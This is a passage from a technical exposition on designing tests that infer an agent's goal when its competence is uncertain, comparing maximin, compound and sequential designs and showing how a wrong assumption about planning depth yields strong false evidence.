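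This does little harm in the running example, where the best shares hardly change with β. It matters more in the depth example, where a near test yields 0.111 nats at any planning depth, while a far test yields 0.328 nats if the agent plans deeply enough and nothing otherwise. A short planning depth is the worst case for every design, so raw maximin uses only near tests, regardless of how much evidence far tests would yield at a greater depth.

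### Dividing by the best attainable evidence

Standardised maximin compares each design with the best the observer could have done at the same competence:

lowest efficiency = minimum over c of [T(design, c) / best attainable T at c]

In the depth example, a design with a share f of far tests has an efficiency of f + 0.34 × (1 − f) if the agent sees far enough, and 1 − f if it does not. The first rises with f and the second falls, so the worst-case efficiency is highest where they are equal, at f = 0.40.

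| Design | Efficiency, depth 10 | Efficiency, depth 5 | Tests to expect 3 nats, depth 10 | Tests to expect 3 nats, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far | 100% | 0% | about 9 | no number is enough |
| All near | 34% | 100% | about 27 | about 27 |
| 40% far, 60% near | 60% | 60% | about 15 | about 45 |

Dividing keeps the least informative level of competence from determining the whole choice of tests, but standardised maximin is still not better for every purpose, as the last column shows. An observer who must reach 3 nats whatever the agent's depth should run only near tests, because 27 are always enough, while the mixture may need 45. Standardised maximin suits an observer who wants to lose no more than a fixed fraction of the available evidence.

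The ratio is undefined at β = 0, where it is zero divided by zero. But it approaches a limit as β shrinks, so the observer can let β come as close to zero as they like. In the running example, the best design approaches 75% conflict tests as β shrinks, and the 71/29 design stays about 99% efficient. The evidence, however, shrinks with the square of β. At β = 0.1, even the best mixture needs more than a thousand tests to reach 3 nats, so high efficiency does not mean that the observer can run enough tests.

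### The range is a judgement

The observer has to choose the range of planning depths, and the calculation does not show whether that range is wrong. If the observer allows depths from 8 to 20, standardised maximin uses only far tests, and the lowest efficiency over that range is 100%. But a program with a depth of 5 would choose at random in all of those tests.

A wider range avoids such omissions but can reduce the design's worst-case efficiency. Braess and Dette (2007), in *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs*, study how to estimate the unknown decay rate k of a quantity that equals e^(−kx) at a setting x between 0 and 1. If k were known, the best design would take every measurement at x = 1/k. When k can be anywhere from 1 to 10, the standardised maximin design uses two settings. When k can be anywhere from 1 to 200, the design uses six, and its worst-case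 efficiency drops from about 48% to about 27%.

Braess and Dette prove that the number of settings grows without limit as the range widens, if a design built for a wrong guess loses efficiency fast enough. They found that every model they knew of met this condition. The condition is weaker for maximin designs than for Bayesian ones, which explains why maximin designs usually use more settings.

Widening the range does not always change the design. In the earlier problem of telling a constant response from a quadratic one, a uniform prior from −3 to 3 on the ratio of slope to curvature produced a design that was 13% efficient when there was no slope. For the same range, Dette and colleagues derive a worst-case design that puts 5/16 of the measurements at each end and 3/8 in the middle, and they get the same design for a range of −1 to 1. Its lowest efficiency is 64%. It is 94% efficient with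 no slope and 65% efficient at a ratio of 3, where the design from the uniform prior is 97% efficient. Even with no limit on the ratio, the lowest efficiency stays just under 64%.

### The prior behind a worst-case design

A worst-case design can be chosen without a prior, but it is also the best design for some prior, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. Dette and colleagues state this link for the T-criterion, under regularity conditions. The link can also be used to check a proposed design.

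In the depth example, if the observer averages efficiencies, the least favourable prior gives a 60% probability that the agent sees far enough. Under that prior, every mixture of near and far tests has an average efficiency of 60%, so averaging can neither improve on the 40/60 design nor single it out. If the observer averages T instead, the equivalent prior is 34%, the probability at which averaged T switched from near to far tests.

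*An equivalence theorem for design optimality with respect to a multi-objective criterion* (Tommasi, Rodríguez-Díaz and López-Fidalgo, 2023) proves a version for any finite list of criteria. A design has the highest possible minimum efficiency if and only if it is Bayesian-optimal for some prior that gives weight only to the criteria on which it is least efficient. The paper does not cover parameter uncertainty, but an observer with a finite list of competence levels can treat each level as a criterion.

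To check whether a design is optimal, the observer looks for weights on the worst-served criteria such that moving budget towards any test already in use leaves the weighted average unchanged. The design is optimal if such weights exist and moving budget towards any unused test would not raise the average. In an example with four criteria, Tommasi and colleagues found a candidate design with an efficiency of 47.8% on two criteria and higher efficiencies on the other two. No weights passed the check, and a further search found a design whose lowest efficiency was 49.7%.

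Their second example compares four models of a toxic response, which differ in whether the decline has a floor and whether it has an extra shape parameter. The best compromise design has efficiencies of 70.5%, 68.2%, 87.1% and 68.2% for the four pairwise comparisons. The prior puts 57% of its weight on the second comparison, 43% on the fourth and none on the others. A comparison gets zero weight when other comparisons limit the design, so the design can still be efficient for it.

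Dette, Haines and Imhof use the connection to compute worst-case designs. The lowest efficiency is hard to maximise because it has kinks where one level of competence replaces another as the worst. They replace it with a smooth average:

[average over the prior of efficiency^q]^(1/q)

As q falls towards minus infinity, low efficiencies get more weight and the average approaches the minimum. With even odds on the two depths, the best share of far tests is 24% as q approaches 0, 32% at q = −1 and 38% at q = −10, and it approaches 40%, the worst-case share. The prior hardly matters in the limit, as long as it covers the whole range. The theorem assumes that the criterion is positive everywhere, which again excludes β = 0.

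### How low can the lowest efficiency be?

Dette and colleagues consider two models that are linear in their coefficients, where the larger one adds s terms to the smaller. They prove that the standardised maximin design has an efficiency of at least 1/s at every parameter value in the range, however wide the range is.

The proof compares two quantities. Let l be the list of extra coefficients, and let ψ(x) be the part of the extra terms at setting x that the smaller model cannot imitate. A design's T is lᵀMl, where M is the average of ψψᵀ over its measurements. No design can have a T above the largest value of (l · ψ(x))². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

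(l · ψ(x))² ≤ lᵀMl × ψ(x)ᵀM⁻¹ψ(x)

and there is a design for which the last factor never exceeds s. It is the design that estimates the s extra coefficients most precisely as a group. Its T is therefore at least 1/s of the best attainable, whatever l is, and the worst-case design's lowest efficiency must be at least as high. A quadratic has two more terms than a constant, so the floor there is 50%, below the 64% that the design achieves.

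Boltzmann choices are not linear in this sense, so the theorem does not cover goal inference, but a cruder argument does. If the observer lists k levels of competence and gives an equal share of the budget to the best design for each, the efficiency at each level is at least 1/k, because the other tests cannot reduce the evidence from that level's share. With two depths, this guarantees a minimum efficiency of 50%, and the 40/60 design raises the minimum to 60%.

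The theorem does not cover the Michaelis–Menten and EMAX dose–response models either, but the worst-case design still does well on them. When the true baseline is −1, a design computed for a baseline of −¼ falls below 15% efficiency for some parameter values, while the worst-case design has an efficiency of about 65% for every levelling-off constant from 2 to 6. The worst-case design does better because it is computed for a range of baselines rather than one.

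### A worst case over whole models

The true agent may not follow any Boltzmann rule, whatever its β. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* therefore takes the worst case over probability models instead of parameter values. It describes a game between an experimenter and an opponent called nature:

1. The experimenter states a nominal model, which consists of a prior on the unknown and the probability of each result.
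2. The experimenter chooses a rule for picking designs, which may be random. Nature knows the rule but not which design it will pick.
3. Nature replaces the nominal model with another one. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two may not exceed a fixed budget.
4. The experimenter's payoff is the expected improvement in the log-probability that they give to the truth.

Without the budget, nature can make the results independent of the unknown, so every design scores zero. This is another form of the β = 0 problem, and the budget serves the same purpose as the range.

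With a budget, the worst-case payoff has a closed form, Sibson's α-mutual information, where α lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the budget grows. At α = 1 the payoff is the ordinary expected information gain, and as α approaches 0 it goes to 0 for every design. When α is close to 1, the payoff is approximately the ordinary expected gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain, so the criterion favors designs whose results vary less in how much information they give.

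Under the same calculation, the experimenter should raise each likelihood to the power α before updating, which weakens the evidence. In the running example, a choice in a conflict test gives odds of e^β to 1, so with α = 0.5 and an assumed β of 2, the odds drop from 7.4 to 2.7. Assuming a β of 1 would give the same odds. For conflict tests, guarding against a wrong model therefore has the same effect as underestimating β, which is the safer error according to earlier results.

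The paper tests the method on two simulated problems in which the nominal model is wrong. In a linear regression, the real errors have heavier tails than assumed. In an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two variants, the real counts vary more than assumed. In 10,000 simulations of each, the typical error of the best design's estimates fell from 0.257 at α = 1 to 0.247 at α = 0.056 in the regression. In the A/B test it fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.115, then rose slightly at a lower α. Both the design and the analysis changed with α, so these figures do not show how much the choice of tests contributed.

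Strong caution can lead a design to stop testing one option altogether. In the A/B test with 100 subjects, the ordinary design gave 41 of them to the first variant, but the robust design gave it none at α = 0.147 and below. The experimenter then learned about only one of the two success rates and relied on the prior for the other. The overall error was still lower than at α = 1 for α between 0.022 and 0.147, but it was higher at α = 0.011 (0.120 against 0.106). At all these values, the experiment provided no data for comparing the two variants. An observer testing for goals should check whether a robust design has a similar gap, for example no conflict tests.

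The random rule for picking designs deals with a separate problem, error in the simulations usually needed to estimate the worst-case payoff. An experimenter who picks the design with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. The rule instead picks designs at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated payoff. In a ten-dimensional regression, picking the highest estimate gave a payoff that fell short of the best design's by 0.327 on average, compared with 0.077 for the random rule. With sixteen times as many simulated experiments, the shortfalls were 0.282 and 0.018.

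### Nuisance states that persist through an experiment

Fotias (2026), in *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability*, objects to judging tests by information at all when a nuisance parameter keeps the same value throughout an experiment. Suppose the program may confuse the coin with the exit. With goal A, a competent program goes to the coin and a confused one goes to the exit. With goal B, the choices are reversed. An observer who knew whether the program was confused could tell its goal from one conflict test, but without that knowledge the observer could not be certain of the goal, because each choice fits both goals.

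Fotias calls this aliasing, and proves that it can mislead an experimenter who uses either averaging or worst-case reasoning. The proof compares an aliased experiment with a noisier one whose errors do not depend on the nuisance state. If the confusing states are rare enough, the aliased experiment has the higher expected information gain. It also has the higher worst-case gain if the experimenter calculates the gain separately for each nuisance state and takes the lowest, because each calculation assumes that the state is known.

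The discrimination value T avoids this mistake, provided the observer allows the rival to be confused too. A confused agent with goal B then behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with goal A, so T is zero. This result depends on taking the minimum over the rival's competence, and taking the worst case over the true agent's competence cannot replace that step.

Fotias's own criterion uses the expected size of a set of hypotheses instead of information. The experimenter reports the hypotheses that the data don't rule out, and chooses the experiment that makes this set smallest on average, subject to a limit on how often the set excludes the truth. The limit can apply to every nuisance state, to the average state, or to the worst fraction δ of states. Suppose there are four hypotheses, the limit is 5%, and confusing states occur 1% of the time. If the limit applies to every state, the aliased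 experiment leaves an average of 3.8 hypotheses, while the noisier experiment leaves one. If the limit applies to the worst fraction δ and δ is 20% or more, the aliased experiment also leaves one, because the rare confusing states then have little weight.

Fotias trains a program on one set of simulated cases to score how well each hypothesis fits the results, picks an experiment using a second set, and sets the thresholds for exclusion using a third. One application asks whether an underground reservoir contains one channel or two, with the channels' shape and rock as nuisance states. The experimenter chooses among nine ways of pumping the wells. The data come from 24,000 simulated reservoirs.

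| Limit applies to | Average number of hypotheses left | False exclusion in worst 5%, one channel | False exclusion in worst 5%, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reservoir | 1.05 | 43% | 88% |
| Worst 5% of reservoirs | 1.79 | 1.4% | 0.3% |

The two limits led to different pumping tests, although the second choice won only narrowly. The stricter rule nearly always avoids the wrong answer by declining to answer. It keeps an average of 1.79 of the 2 hypotheses, which means it keeps both in about 79% of cases.

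A second application, with three candidate mechanisms for the oxidation of methane and 81 reactor settings, had a better result. The limit held for the worst 5% of nuisance states with 95% confidence, and the rule left an average of 1.75 mechanisms. But the criterion chose the same setting as expected information gain, so the example supports the calibration more than the choice of experiment. In a third application, with three types of rock formation and few sensors, some experiments that left smaller sets also excluded the truth more often. One left an average set of 2.38, against 2.76 for the experiment with the most information, but its rate of false exclusion in the worst 5% of states was 37%, against 11%.

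Limiting false exclusions in rare states takes many cases. Fotias shows that a procedure that assumes nothing about the distribution of states, and has made no false exclusions, needs at least about ln(1/r) / (limit × δ) independent nuisance states, where r is the accepted risk of a wrong certificate. That is about 1,200 states when the limit, δ and r are all 5%. Repeated tests of one agent count as one state because its competence does not change, so an observer would need about 1,200 agents with a known goal and independently varying competence. This is feasible with simulated agents but rarely with people.

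### Are worst-case designs too cautious?

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* acknowledges that its designs may be overly conservative. An observer who is 95% sure that the program looks far enough ahead, but uses the 40/60 design, chooses tests as if that probability were 34%, the least favourable prior for averaged T. On the observer's own beliefs, the design gives 39% less evidence per test than far tests alone.

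The number of extra tests is limited and known in advance. If the program plans far enough ahead, the 40/60 design needs about 15 tests where 9 would have been enough. If it doesn't, far tests alone never reveal the goal, however many the observer runs. The six extra tests are worth running when tests take few resources and a wrong belief about depth would go unnoticed, but not when each test takes many resources and earlier evidence about depth is strong.

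Dette and colleagues treat the choice between averaging and the worst case as partly a matter of taste. They suggest averaging when some parameter values are clearly more likely than others, and otherwise using either the worst case or a prior that favours no values. Their wide-prior design did badly when there was no slope, which is a reason to prefer the worst case when no values are clearly more likely. Fotias's δ lets the observer choose a position between averaging and the worst case, for example by protecting against the worst tenth of cases and accepting the risk in the rarest ones.

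## Choosing tests that also measure competence

An observer who does not know how able the agent is can average over competence or guard against the worst case, but can also use some of the tests to measure β, the lapse rate or the planning depth. Those tests may give less evidence about the goal, but they show how many more tests the agent will need and which kinds will work on it. They also reduce the risk of negative interference, where a wrong belief about competence leads the observer away from the true goal. How much evidence about the goal the observer gives up depends on whether the tests that measure competence also help to separate the goals.

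### Precision as an aim

Suppose the program in the platform game has goal A and β = 2, and the observer wants to estimate both β and the lapse rate λ, which is really zero. Each test contributes a 2 × 2 matrix of Fisher information:

J = v vᵀ / [p × (1 − p)], where v = (gap × p × (1 − p), ½ − p)

Here p is the probability that the agent takes option 1, and v lists how fast p changes as β and λ change. The information matrix M is the average of J over the tests in the design. The larger its determinant, the smaller the region of values of β and λ that the data leave plausible. A D-optimal design maximises this determinant. With m unknown parameters, a design's D-efficiency is

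D-efficiency = (det M / largest attainable det M)^(1/m)

Taking the root lets the ratio be read in terms of the number of tests, so a design with a D-efficiency of 50% needs twice as many tests as the best design to reach the same precision.

With only conflict and agreement tests, det M is proportional to the product of their shares, so the D-optimal design is an even split, whatever β is. *Locally optimal designs for generalized linear models within the family of Kiefer* (2019) gives the general rule that a D-optimal design with as many kinds of test as parameters gives each kind the same share.

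An observer who cares about only some of the parameters can use Ds-optimality, which maximises det M divided by the determinant of the block of M for the other parameters. For a single parameter, this minimises the variance of its estimate. If the observer wants to estimate β and treats λ as a nuisance parameter, the Ds-optimal design has 90% conflict tests. The other 10% are agreement tests, because a missed coin could be a lapse and an easy test helps to rule that out. If the observer wants to estimate λ instead, the design has only 31% conflict tests.

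Experimenters have also used Ds-optimality to choose between models, by embedding the competing models in a larger one and estimating the parameter on which they differ. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi count this approach among the first attempts at the problem. In the platform game, the larger model is an agent with one weight for coins and another for finishing, and goal B is the special case in which coins have zero weight. Without lapses, the Ds-optimal design for the coin weight has 31% conflict tests. Its discrimination value T is 0.28 nats per test, 67% of the 71/29 design's, so the observer would need about 50% more tests. Agreement tests measure the sum of the two weights, and a precise estimate takes many of them because the agent almost never walks into the pit. But rejecting goal B only requires showing that the coin weight is not zero.

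### Adding discrimination to precision

Atkinson combined the two aims in 2008 in the DT criterion. One reason for doing so was a common defect of T-optimal designs, which Atkinson and Bogacka (2011), in *Optimum Designs for the Equality of Parameters in Enzyme Inhibition Kinetic Models*, describe: when the larger model has several extra parameters, the design typically has too few kinds of test to estimate them all. The criterion is

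DT = κ × ln T + (1 − κ) × (1/m) × ln det M

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on discrimination. Doubling the number of tests doubles the total evidence but multiplies the determinant of the total information by 2^m. Dividing by m corrects for this, so losing 10% of either efficiency costs the same as losing 10% of the tests that served that aim.

As with T alone, an equivalence theorem lets the observer check a design. Let K be the evidence that a test gives against the best-fitting rival, and let d be the trace of M⁻¹J, which measures how much the test adds to the precision of the estimates. The design is optimal if and only if every available test satisfies

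κ × K / T + (1 − κ) × d / m ≤ 1

with equality for the tests the design uses.

In the running example, equal weights (κ = ½) give a design with 62% conflict tests and 38% agreement tests. A conflict test provides 1.19 times the design's average evidence about the goal and 0.81 times its average information about competence. For an agreement test, the figures are 0.69 and 1.31. Each test's two figures average 1, as the theorem requires.

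The table compares this design with the best designs for each aim. The standard errors are large-sample approximations for 100 tests. The standard error for the lapse rate is rough, because an agent that never lapses makes hardly any mistakes at the pit.

| Conflict / agreement | T-efficiency | D-efficiency | Standard error of β | Standard error of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 (estimation only) | 89% | 100% | 0.46 | 1.6 points |
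| 62 / 38 (equal weights) | 98% | 97% | 0.42 | 1.8 points |
| 71 / 29 (discrimination only) | 100% | 91% | 0.39 | 2.0 points |

The compromise loses only 2 or 3% on each aim. Agreement tests are useful for both aims because they show whether the agent is clumsy, and a clumsy agent with goal B is the hardest rival to exclude. The two single-purpose designs therefore use the same kinds of test in fairly similar shares. Each efficiency curve is also flat near its top, so moving about halfway from one design to the other loses much less than half of what moving all the way would. An observer who cares about β but not about lapses loses nothing by using the 71/29 design, which estimates β better than the even split does.

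Atkinson's criterion uses squared differences for discrimination. Tommasi (2009), in *Optimal designs for both model discrimination and parameter estimation*, replaced them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and named the result DKL-optimality. It also removes the need to declare one model true, because it is a weighted geometric mean of four efficiencies:

DKL = (T-efficiency if A is true)^α₁ × (T-efficiency if B is true)^α₂ × (D-efficiency under A)^α₃ × (D-efficiency under B)^α₄

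The four weights add up to 1. In the running example, A and B are mirror images, so setting each weight to ¼ gives the 62/38 design again. *An adaptive sequential optimum design for model selection and parameter estimation* (May and Tommasi, 2011) extends the criterion and its equivalence theorem to any number of models, each containing the one before.

### Picking the weight

Few observers could say in advance what κ they want, and a weight of ½ does not mean that half the tests serve each aim. The usual method is to compute the best design for many values of κ, plot each design's T-efficiency and D-efficiency against κ, and choose from the plot. In the running example, the share of conflict tests rises from 50% at κ = 0 to 71% at κ = 1. The two efficiencies are equal at κ = 0.48, at just over 97%.

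Lecture notes from the LTCC, a London training centre for doctoral students in mathematics, apply the method to a two-step chemical reaction. Each step has a rate and an order, which describes how the speed depends on concentration. The notes combine a D-criterion for the two rates with a Ds-criterion for the two orders. When the weight on the orders is near 0, the design is good only for the rates, and when it is near 1, only for the orders. At a weight of 0.73, the design is about 96% efficient both for the orders and for all four parameters together.

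An observer may find it easier to set a minimum efficiency for one aim than to decide how much weight to give it. Pukelsheim and Rosenberger, in *Experimental Designs for Model Discrimination*, describe three approaches: mixing the criteria, as DT does; adding tests to an existing design; and optimising one aim subject to a prescribed efficiency on the others. In the running example, an observer who takes the last approach, requiring a D-efficiency of at least 95% and otherwise maximising T, gets a design with 66% conflict tests and a T-efficiency of 99%.

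The experimenter also has to choose which mean of the efficiencies to maximise. *Compound optimal design of experiments* (Duarte, Atkinson and Oliveira, 2025) computes designs for both the geometric and the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is zero whenever one efficiency is zero, so maximising it never selects a design that is useless for one aim. Maximising the arithmetic mean can select such a design if the other aim has enough weight.

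### What the compromise costs elsewhere

Atkinson and Bogacka measured the trade-off for a drug that slows an enzyme. The experimenter sets the concentrations of the drug and of the substance the enzyme works on, then records the reaction speed. The larger model has four parameters, including separate constants for two ways the drug can bind. The smaller model makes those two constants equal. The quantity δ is half the difference between their reciprocals, so the smaller model is right when δ = 0. They computed several designs for values of δ up to 0.45.

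| Design | T-efficiency, δ from 0.1 to 0.45 | D-efficiency, δ from 0.1 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 72% falling to 69% | 100% |
| T-optimal | 100% | 78% falling to 77% |
| Ds-optimal for δ | 99% falling to 88% | 77% falling to 72% |
| Grid of 121 settings | 1% rising to 3% | 6% rising to 9% |

The D-optimal and T-optimal designs use four similar settings and differ mainly in the share of measurements each setting gets. The D-optimal design gives each setting a quarter of the measurements, while the T-optimal design gives nearly half to one setting and less than a tenth to another. Each design loses between a fifth and a third of the efficiency on the other's aim, two to three times the loss in the running example. Atkinson and Bogacka did not compute a compromise, but their figures imply a lower limit on how well one could do. T and the m-th root of det M are both concave in the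 shares, so an experimenter who divided the measurements equally between the two designs would keep at least 84% of the T-efficiency and 88% of the D-efficiency.

The grid, which Atkinson and Bogacka describe as typical of the field, is far worse than any of these. It spreads the drug concentration evenly from 0 to 100, while none of the optimal designs goes above about 4. An observer who tests an agent on an even spread of situations could similarly waste tests if most of those situations are too easy or too hard to be informative.

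The Ds row shows why T and Ds are not interchangeable. The two criteria give the same design for linear models that differ by one parameter, but the model here is nonlinear, and the Ds design relies on an approximation around δ = 0 that gets worse as δ grows.

Estimating the parameters of both rival models adds another conflict. Waterhouse, Eccleston and Duffull, in *Optimal Designs For Parameter Estimation And Model Discrimination*, compared ways of choosing doses when a drug's effect follows either a straight line or a curve that levels off. Three of the methods gave designs that were 86 to 90% efficient for telling the models apart (T-efficiency) and 92 to 100% efficient for estimating the curve, but only 67 or 68% efficient for estimating the line. No design was best on all three criteria. A fourth method, a random search on all three at once, found a small class of designs, including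 those from the other methods, that were at least 65% efficient for the line, 90% for the curve and 85% for discrimination.

The loss from not knowing the agent's competence grows further when the observer needs different tests to separate the goals and to measure competence. In the earlier level, two equally long paths lead to the exit and one has a coin worth 2. Each path test there gives 0.60 nats, whatever the β of an agent with goal B. Suppose the observer's only other test is the agreement test at the pit. Path tests do not constrain the competence of an agent with goal B, so agreement tests add no evidence about the goal. T is then 0.60 times the share of path tests, and the T-efficiency equals that share.

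The best design for discrimination uses only path tests, but its D-efficiency is zero because one kind of test cannot separate a low β from a high lapse rate. With equal weights, the DT-optimal design has 75% path tests, a T-efficiency of 75% and a D-efficiency of 87%. The two efficiency curves cross at 80%, so any design loses at least a fifth on one aim. Each path test the observer gives up lowers T-efficiency by the same amount.

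More nuisance parameters make this worse. If only one kind of test separates the goals, and the observer needs m kinds to estimate m parameters, the discriminating tests get a share of κ + (1 − κ)/m. With four parameters and equal weights, that share is 62.5%, so the observer loses more than a third of the evidence about the goal. In such a case, an observer who wants only the goal should set κ to 1, since the verdict on goal B does not depend on the agent's β.

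Tommasi (2024), in *Optimal design of experiments for model discrimination*, gives a real example of a design that serves only one aim. The experimenter wants to know whether the errors around a Hill model, an S-shaped dose–response curve with four parameters, have a constant size or grow with the response. The KL-optimal design puts 23% of the measurements at the lowest dose and 77% at the highest, but two doses are too few to determine the four parameters.

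A narrow design can also leave a mistake in its assumptions undetected. The LTCC notes give the example of estimating the peak concentration of a drug in a horse's blood. The best design takes every measurement at the time when the nominal parameters place the peak, so if the peak came later, the measurements could not show it. Similarly, an observer who ran only path tests could not tell whether the program lapsed often and would have to assume a lapse rate. This is a reason to keep some weight on estimation even when the observer only wants to know the program's goal.

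### Total entropy

DT and DKL rely on nominal values. An observer with a prior on competence can instead use the total entropy criterion, which Borth proposed in 1975. It measures the information a test gives about the goal and the competence together, and the chain rule of information theory splits that into two parts:

I(goal and competence; choice) = I(goal; choice) + I(competence; choice | goal)

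The first part is targeted information gain, and the second is the quantity that Sloman and colleagues proposed for choosing tests of competence.

If β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2 under either goal, the two parts add up to 0.17 nats for a conflict test and 0.14 for an agreement test. An observer who maximises total entropy therefore begins with a conflict test. After the first choice, another conflict test would give 0.12 nats and an agreement test would still give 0.14, so this observer switches to an agreement test to measure competence. An observer who maximises targeted information gain would run a second conflict test instead. After two tests, the expected information about the goal is 0.11 nats for the first observer and 0.16 for the second.

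Total entropy gives a nat about β the same weight as a nat about the goal, and the observer cannot adjust this. Information about the goal cannot exceed ln 2 nats, while information about a continuous β keeps growing, roughly as half the logarithm of the number of informative tests. As the goal becomes clear, an observer who follows total entropy will therefore use more and more of the tests to measure competence. That suits someone who wants to predict the agent's later behaviour, but someone who only wants to know the goal should stop testing once it is clear.

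Moffat, Hainy and colleagues (2019), in *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments*, tested the criterion on a biological problem. The experimenter gives a predator between 1 and 300 prey and counts how many it eats in 24 hours. It is unknown whether the predator's appetite follows a simple curve or an S-shaped one, and whether the counts vary more than a binomial distribution allows. The possible answers give four models, each with unknown parameters. For each true model, Moffat and colleagues simulated 10 parameter settings, with 30 runs of 25 observations per setting. They chose the number of prey one trial at a time, all in advance, or at random.

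For all four models, choosing one trial at a time gave the true model a higher probability and estimated its parameters more precisely than choosing the trials in advance. A single short run can still mislead. In the worked example, the true model's probability rose from 25% to 62% after two trials, then fell to 47% after four. McGree (2017), in *Developments of the total entropy utility function*, shows how to compute the criterion efficiently for discrete data, such as counts or an agent's choices.

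### Measuring competence first

Sequential schemes change the aim as results come in. May and Tommasi start from a DKL-optimal design at nominal parameter values, run a batch of tests, select a model, estimate its parameters, and compute a new design from the estimates. The weight on estimating each model's parameters is the square of the proportion of rounds in which the experimenter selected that model, and discrimination gets the remaining weight. If two models are selected equally often, estimation gets ¼ for each and discrimination gets ½. If the experimenter selects the same model every round, discrimination gets nothing. They prove that the probability of selecting the true model tends to 1 and that the design tends to the D-optimal one for that model. *Robust discrimination designs* (Wiens, 2009) likewise moves from discrimination towards estimation or prediction as one model becomes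 favoured.

These schemes end with estimation because the experimenter wants a fitted model. An observer who wants to learn the agent's goal has reason to reverse the order, measuring competence in a pilot stage and then choosing the tests that best separate the goals for an agent of that competence. Agreement tests suit the pilot because the agent should behave the same way under both goals, so the observer can use them without knowing which goal it has. The simulations by Ghosal and colleagues instead measured β on tasks where the reward was known.

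In the depth example, a pilot can keep the observer from wasting tests. The agent has β = 1, and far conflict tests are the best choice if its planning depth is 10 but worthless if it is 5. The pilot consists of five agreement tests in which both goals favour the same option by 3 and the rewards are eight steps away. An agent that sees the rewards takes the better option 95% of the time, and one that does not picks at random. If the agent takes the better option all five times, it passes and the observer goes on to far conflict tests. Otherwise the observer uses near ones. An agent with a depth of 10 passes 78% of the time, and one with a depth of 5 passes 3% of the time.

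| Plan | 3 nats, depth 10 | 3 nats, depth 5 | 6 nats, depth 10 | 6 nats, depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth known in advance | 9 | 27 | 18 | 54 |
| Only near tests | 27 | 27 | 54 | 54 |
| 40% far, 60% near | 15 | 45 | 30 | 90 |
| Five pilot tests, then choose | 18 | 32 | 31 | 59 |

The table gives the expected number of tests, including the pilot. The figures for depth 5 assume that the pilot result is correct. In the 3% of cases where it is wrong, the agent chooses at random in the far tests, and the observer has to notice this and switch.

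If the two depths are equally likely, the pilot plan needs about 25 tests to reach 3 nats, compared with 27 for near tests alone, a difference that hardly justifies the pilot. To reach 6 nats, it needs about 45 tests, compared with 54. The pilot takes five tests regardless of the experiment's length, so it is worthwhile when the observer wants strong evidence or expects to run many tests.

It also helps only when the best test depends on competence. In the running example, the best test hardly depends on it. An observer could use a pilot to predict whether to expect 8 tests or 48, but someone who can continue until the odds are high enough doesn't need the forecast. The same condition explains two results that seem to disagree. In the predator experiments, the best number of prey depends on the unknown parameters, and choosing sequentially worked better. May and Tommasi report a 2004 simulation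 study by Dette and Kwiecien in which fixed designs beat a sequential one. That study used linear models, for which the best design does not depend on the parameter values, so the sequential experimenter had little to learn from the early results.

An observer who must fix every test in advance cannot use results from a pilot and should choose a DT or DKL design, or a worst-case design if the nominal values are doubtful. One who sees each result before choosing the next test can mix the stages instead of running a separate pilot. Moffat and colleagues, citing Borth, acknowledge that looking only one step ahead is still not optimal, because it undervalues tests that mainly help the observer choose later ones.

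An observer who relies on a pilot assumes that the agent will be as competent in the main tests. But a program that plans eight steps ahead along a straight corridor may manage only three in a level full of moving platforms. If the pilot used corridors and the conflict tests use platforms, the observer will choose tests in which the coin is too far away for the agent's planning to reach it.

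## When a competence difference is taken for a goal difference

An observer who overrates an agent's planning can misjudge its goal, as the far tests showed. How strong the false evidence is depends on what else the observer assumes.

Suppose a level of the platform game contains a small coin worth 1, two steps from the program, and a large coin worth 3, eight steps away in the opposite direction. The program has time to fetch only one. Here goal A is to collect as much reward as possible, while under goal B only the small coin has any value. A program with goal A, a β of 2 and a planning depth of 3 does not plan far enough ahead to include the large coin. It therefore compares a coin worth 1 with nothing, and takes the small coin 88% of the time. A program with goal B and the same β also takes the small coin 88% of the time.

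### Strong evidence for the wrong goal

Suppose the program takes the small coin in nine out of ten tests. The table gives the evidence under four analyses, which differ in what they fix and what they fit.

| Analysis | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Depth 10 and β = 2 assumed | 33 nats for goal B |
| Depth 10 assumed, β fitted | 3.7 nats for goal B |
| Depth 10 assumed, β fitted to these tests and 20 agreement tests | 11 nats for goal B |
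| Depth and β both fitted | none |

An observer who assumes a depth of 10 expects a program with goal A to see both coins, prefer the large one by 2, and take the small one in only 1.8% of tests. Each choice of the small coin therefore adds ln(0.88/0.018), or 3.9 nats, in favour of goal B, and the one choice of the large coin subtracts 2.1. The total is 32.9 nats, or odds of about 200 trillion to 1, in favour of a goal the program does not have. Each further test of the same kind adds an average of 3.2 nats in favour of the wrong goal.

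Fitting β while keeping the depth at 10 helps, but not enough. The best-fitting β under goal A is zero, because a random chooser at least takes the small coin half the time. The odds for goal B fall to about 40 to 1, still well past the 20 to 1 at which many observers stop.

A careful observer might now measure β separately, with twenty agreement tests in which everything lies within three steps and the same option is better by 1 under both goals. The program picks that option 18 times. This rules out random choice, the only explanation that kept goal A plausible if the program plans 10 steps ahead, and the evidence for goal B rises to 11 nats. If the observer ran enough agreement tests to pin β at 2, the evidence would return to 33 nats. Measuring β well has made the error about planning depth more damaging.

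Fitting the planning depth is the only way to remove the false evidence. At any depth from 2 to 7, goals A and B predict the same choices, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and would stay at 1 after ten thousand tests.

To tell the goals apart, the observer has to move the coins. If both coins are two steps away, a program with goal A takes the large one 98% of the time, while a program with goal B takes the small one 88% of the time. Suppose the observer adds two such tests and the program takes the large coin in both, as a program with goal A will 96% of the time. The odds are then 32 to 1 for goal A, even after the observer fits β separately under each goal to all twelve choices. If an observer who assumed a depth of 10 and a β of 2 had instead made the distant coin more valuable, the result would have made them even more confident of goal B.

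### How each way of choosing tests can fail

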